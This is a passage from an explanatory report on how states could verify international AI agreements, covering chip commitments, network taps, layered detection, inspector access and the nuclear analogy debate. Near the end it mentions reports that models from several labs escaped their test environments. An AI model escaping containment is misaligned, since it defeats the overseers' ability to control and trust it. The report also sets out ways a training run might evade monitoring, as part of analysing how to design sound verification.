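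Their design starts with cryptographic commitments, short strings that let someone check later that data haven't changed, without revealing the data. They are like the digital fingerprints suggested earlier for activity logs. While a data centre runs, its equipment would produce commitments for the code, data and weights in use, and the other state would keep them. The two states would also build a neutral data centre whose contents neither could read. For each check, the operator would send the real files there in encrypted form. Computers at the neutral site would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and report only the results.

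Some leading chips already have a security feature, called confidential computing, that could produce the commitments. New network equipment could instead produce them for all data passing between machines. In both cases, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and keep watching it.

This system works well against modification, because a changed model produces a different commitment. It also helps when a run is split into many small jobs, since inspectors could check a random sample of them. If they checked 1% of all small jobs, a run split into 1,000 pieces would have about a 0.004% chance of avoiding selection, though the test would still have to identify a selected piece as part of the run. The system does nothing about copies running on machines outside it.

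Harack and colleagues say that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies as "maybe" verifiable after the same effort, and expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons. They estimate that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Several months is a best case, because they also say that the difficulty, cost and timing of the network equipment are still unclear.

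Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the same kinds of devices. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to be able to detect violations without the others. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors for things such as power use, combined with repeating some of the work on trusted computers

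The other three layers are human sources: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say the technical layers can probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure improve substantially, and they don't predict how long that will take.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. The three human layers alone, which could start soonest, would miss it 12.5% of the time, and more often if a small and loyal staff could defeat all three at once.

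### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart think governments could often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. They gave these estimates of development time in November 2024:

| Measure | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| National registers of chips, and inspectors to count them | less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | less than 2 years |
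| A secure processor beside each chip, in one possible version | less than 2 years to design and test |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1 to 5 years |
| Full security built into AI chips | 3 to 5 years |

These are estimates of work still to be done, so two years of waiting doesn't shorten them. Scher and Thiergart also want verification to make cheating many times more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. The 29-day run on the slower campus would then take about eight years.

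Access may be easier to grant at data centres than at missile bases. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors walking through a data centre would see the layout, equipment and cabling they came to check, but would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. They worry that, with millions of chips in use, inspectors couldn't repeat full inspections often, though they could examine a site thoroughly when it joins the system and return for repairs or random checks.

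The draft by Scher and colleagues relies most heavily on access. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and at first give inspectors continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant devices would later reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will doesn't exist and that progress in AI could undermine the plan. Many smuggled chips are already missing from any public account, so whether the plan is technically sufficient depends heavily on how well the coalition searches for them.

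Gathering the chips would not stop better algorithms from making small training runs more powerful, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Most of this ban would be even harder to verify than the ban on biological weapons. A researcher can work out a new training method with a notebook and a few permitted chips, and Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such work. The draft's compute limit is also severe. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit.

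### What 99 inspection mechanisms suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. As mentioned earlier, institutions often supply the inspectors in treaties with many members (47.4% of mechanisms) but rarely in two-party ones (4.9%). If every mechanism belongs to one of these groups, the counts must be 18 of 38 and 3 of 61.

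That leaves 21 mechanisms with institutional inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. With so few cases, the difference may largely reflect how the IAEA and the CTBTO work, so it is weak evidence that creating an institution leads to more remote monitoring.

One proposal is an organisation with three layers. A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, plus any readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a member's request. An anomaly in computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

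The automatic trigger is the most useful new idea here, since no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would need careful tuning, because weekly checks of 100 large sites with a 1% false alarm rate would send inspectors to honest operators about once a week. Operators might also learn what sets it off. Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't estimate how long the system would take to build.

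### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Baker concluded in 2023 that early preparation could make verifying AI agreements about as manageable as nuclear arms control had been. Panda and the international relations scholar Christopher LaRoche criticised the nuclear analogy in a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They accept that nuclear history can offer ideas but not a template, and say the analogy credits nuclear governance with disputed successes. They add that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI, that states built and still control nuclear weapons while companies lead in AI, and that AI has far more uses.

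The disagreement about tracking is technical. Panda and LaRoche are plainly right about weights but less convincing about chips, which are easier to account for than the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. A trial register of chips at a few data centres would show how much of this advantage remains despite smuggling, repairs and bad records.

Fujimoto and Benz, writing about harmful outcomes, say that AI lacks an agreed physical measurement. Baker's argument concerns large-scale development, for which a chip count or power reading is a physical measurement, so they can both be right. How well the scale of a training run indicates danger remains in dispute, but researchers can study it.

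The dispute over secrecy is partly political. Harack and colleagues note that some earlier writers judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering methods that protect private data. They hope such methods can remove much of the political objection, though Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain the main obstacle. A neutral data centre would reduce how much each state has to reveal, but the two governments would still have to agree on where to build it, who guards it and what happens to the files if one side withdraws. Engineers can't settle those questions or decide how much doubt a government should accept.

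The *Foreign Affairs* essay observes that AI has had no event comparable to the atomic bombings of 1945. Recent reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had escaped their test environments alarmed Washington, but Panda and LaRoche doubt that such incidents can sustain public support for lasting oversight. Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack or a near miss involving AI could change this quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for other dangers. If they are right, governments may have little time to develop equipment once the political opportunity appears.

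The critics disagree with Baker about the analogy, but their views on preparation are closer. Like Baker, Panda and McKeon recommend technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. The critics and Baker differ more over what governments should do first. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

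In the running case, national laws requiring companies to keep logs have to come first. But if each country designs its logs alone, the other may have no way to check them. The two governments could agree on a common log format while their legislatures are still writing the laws.
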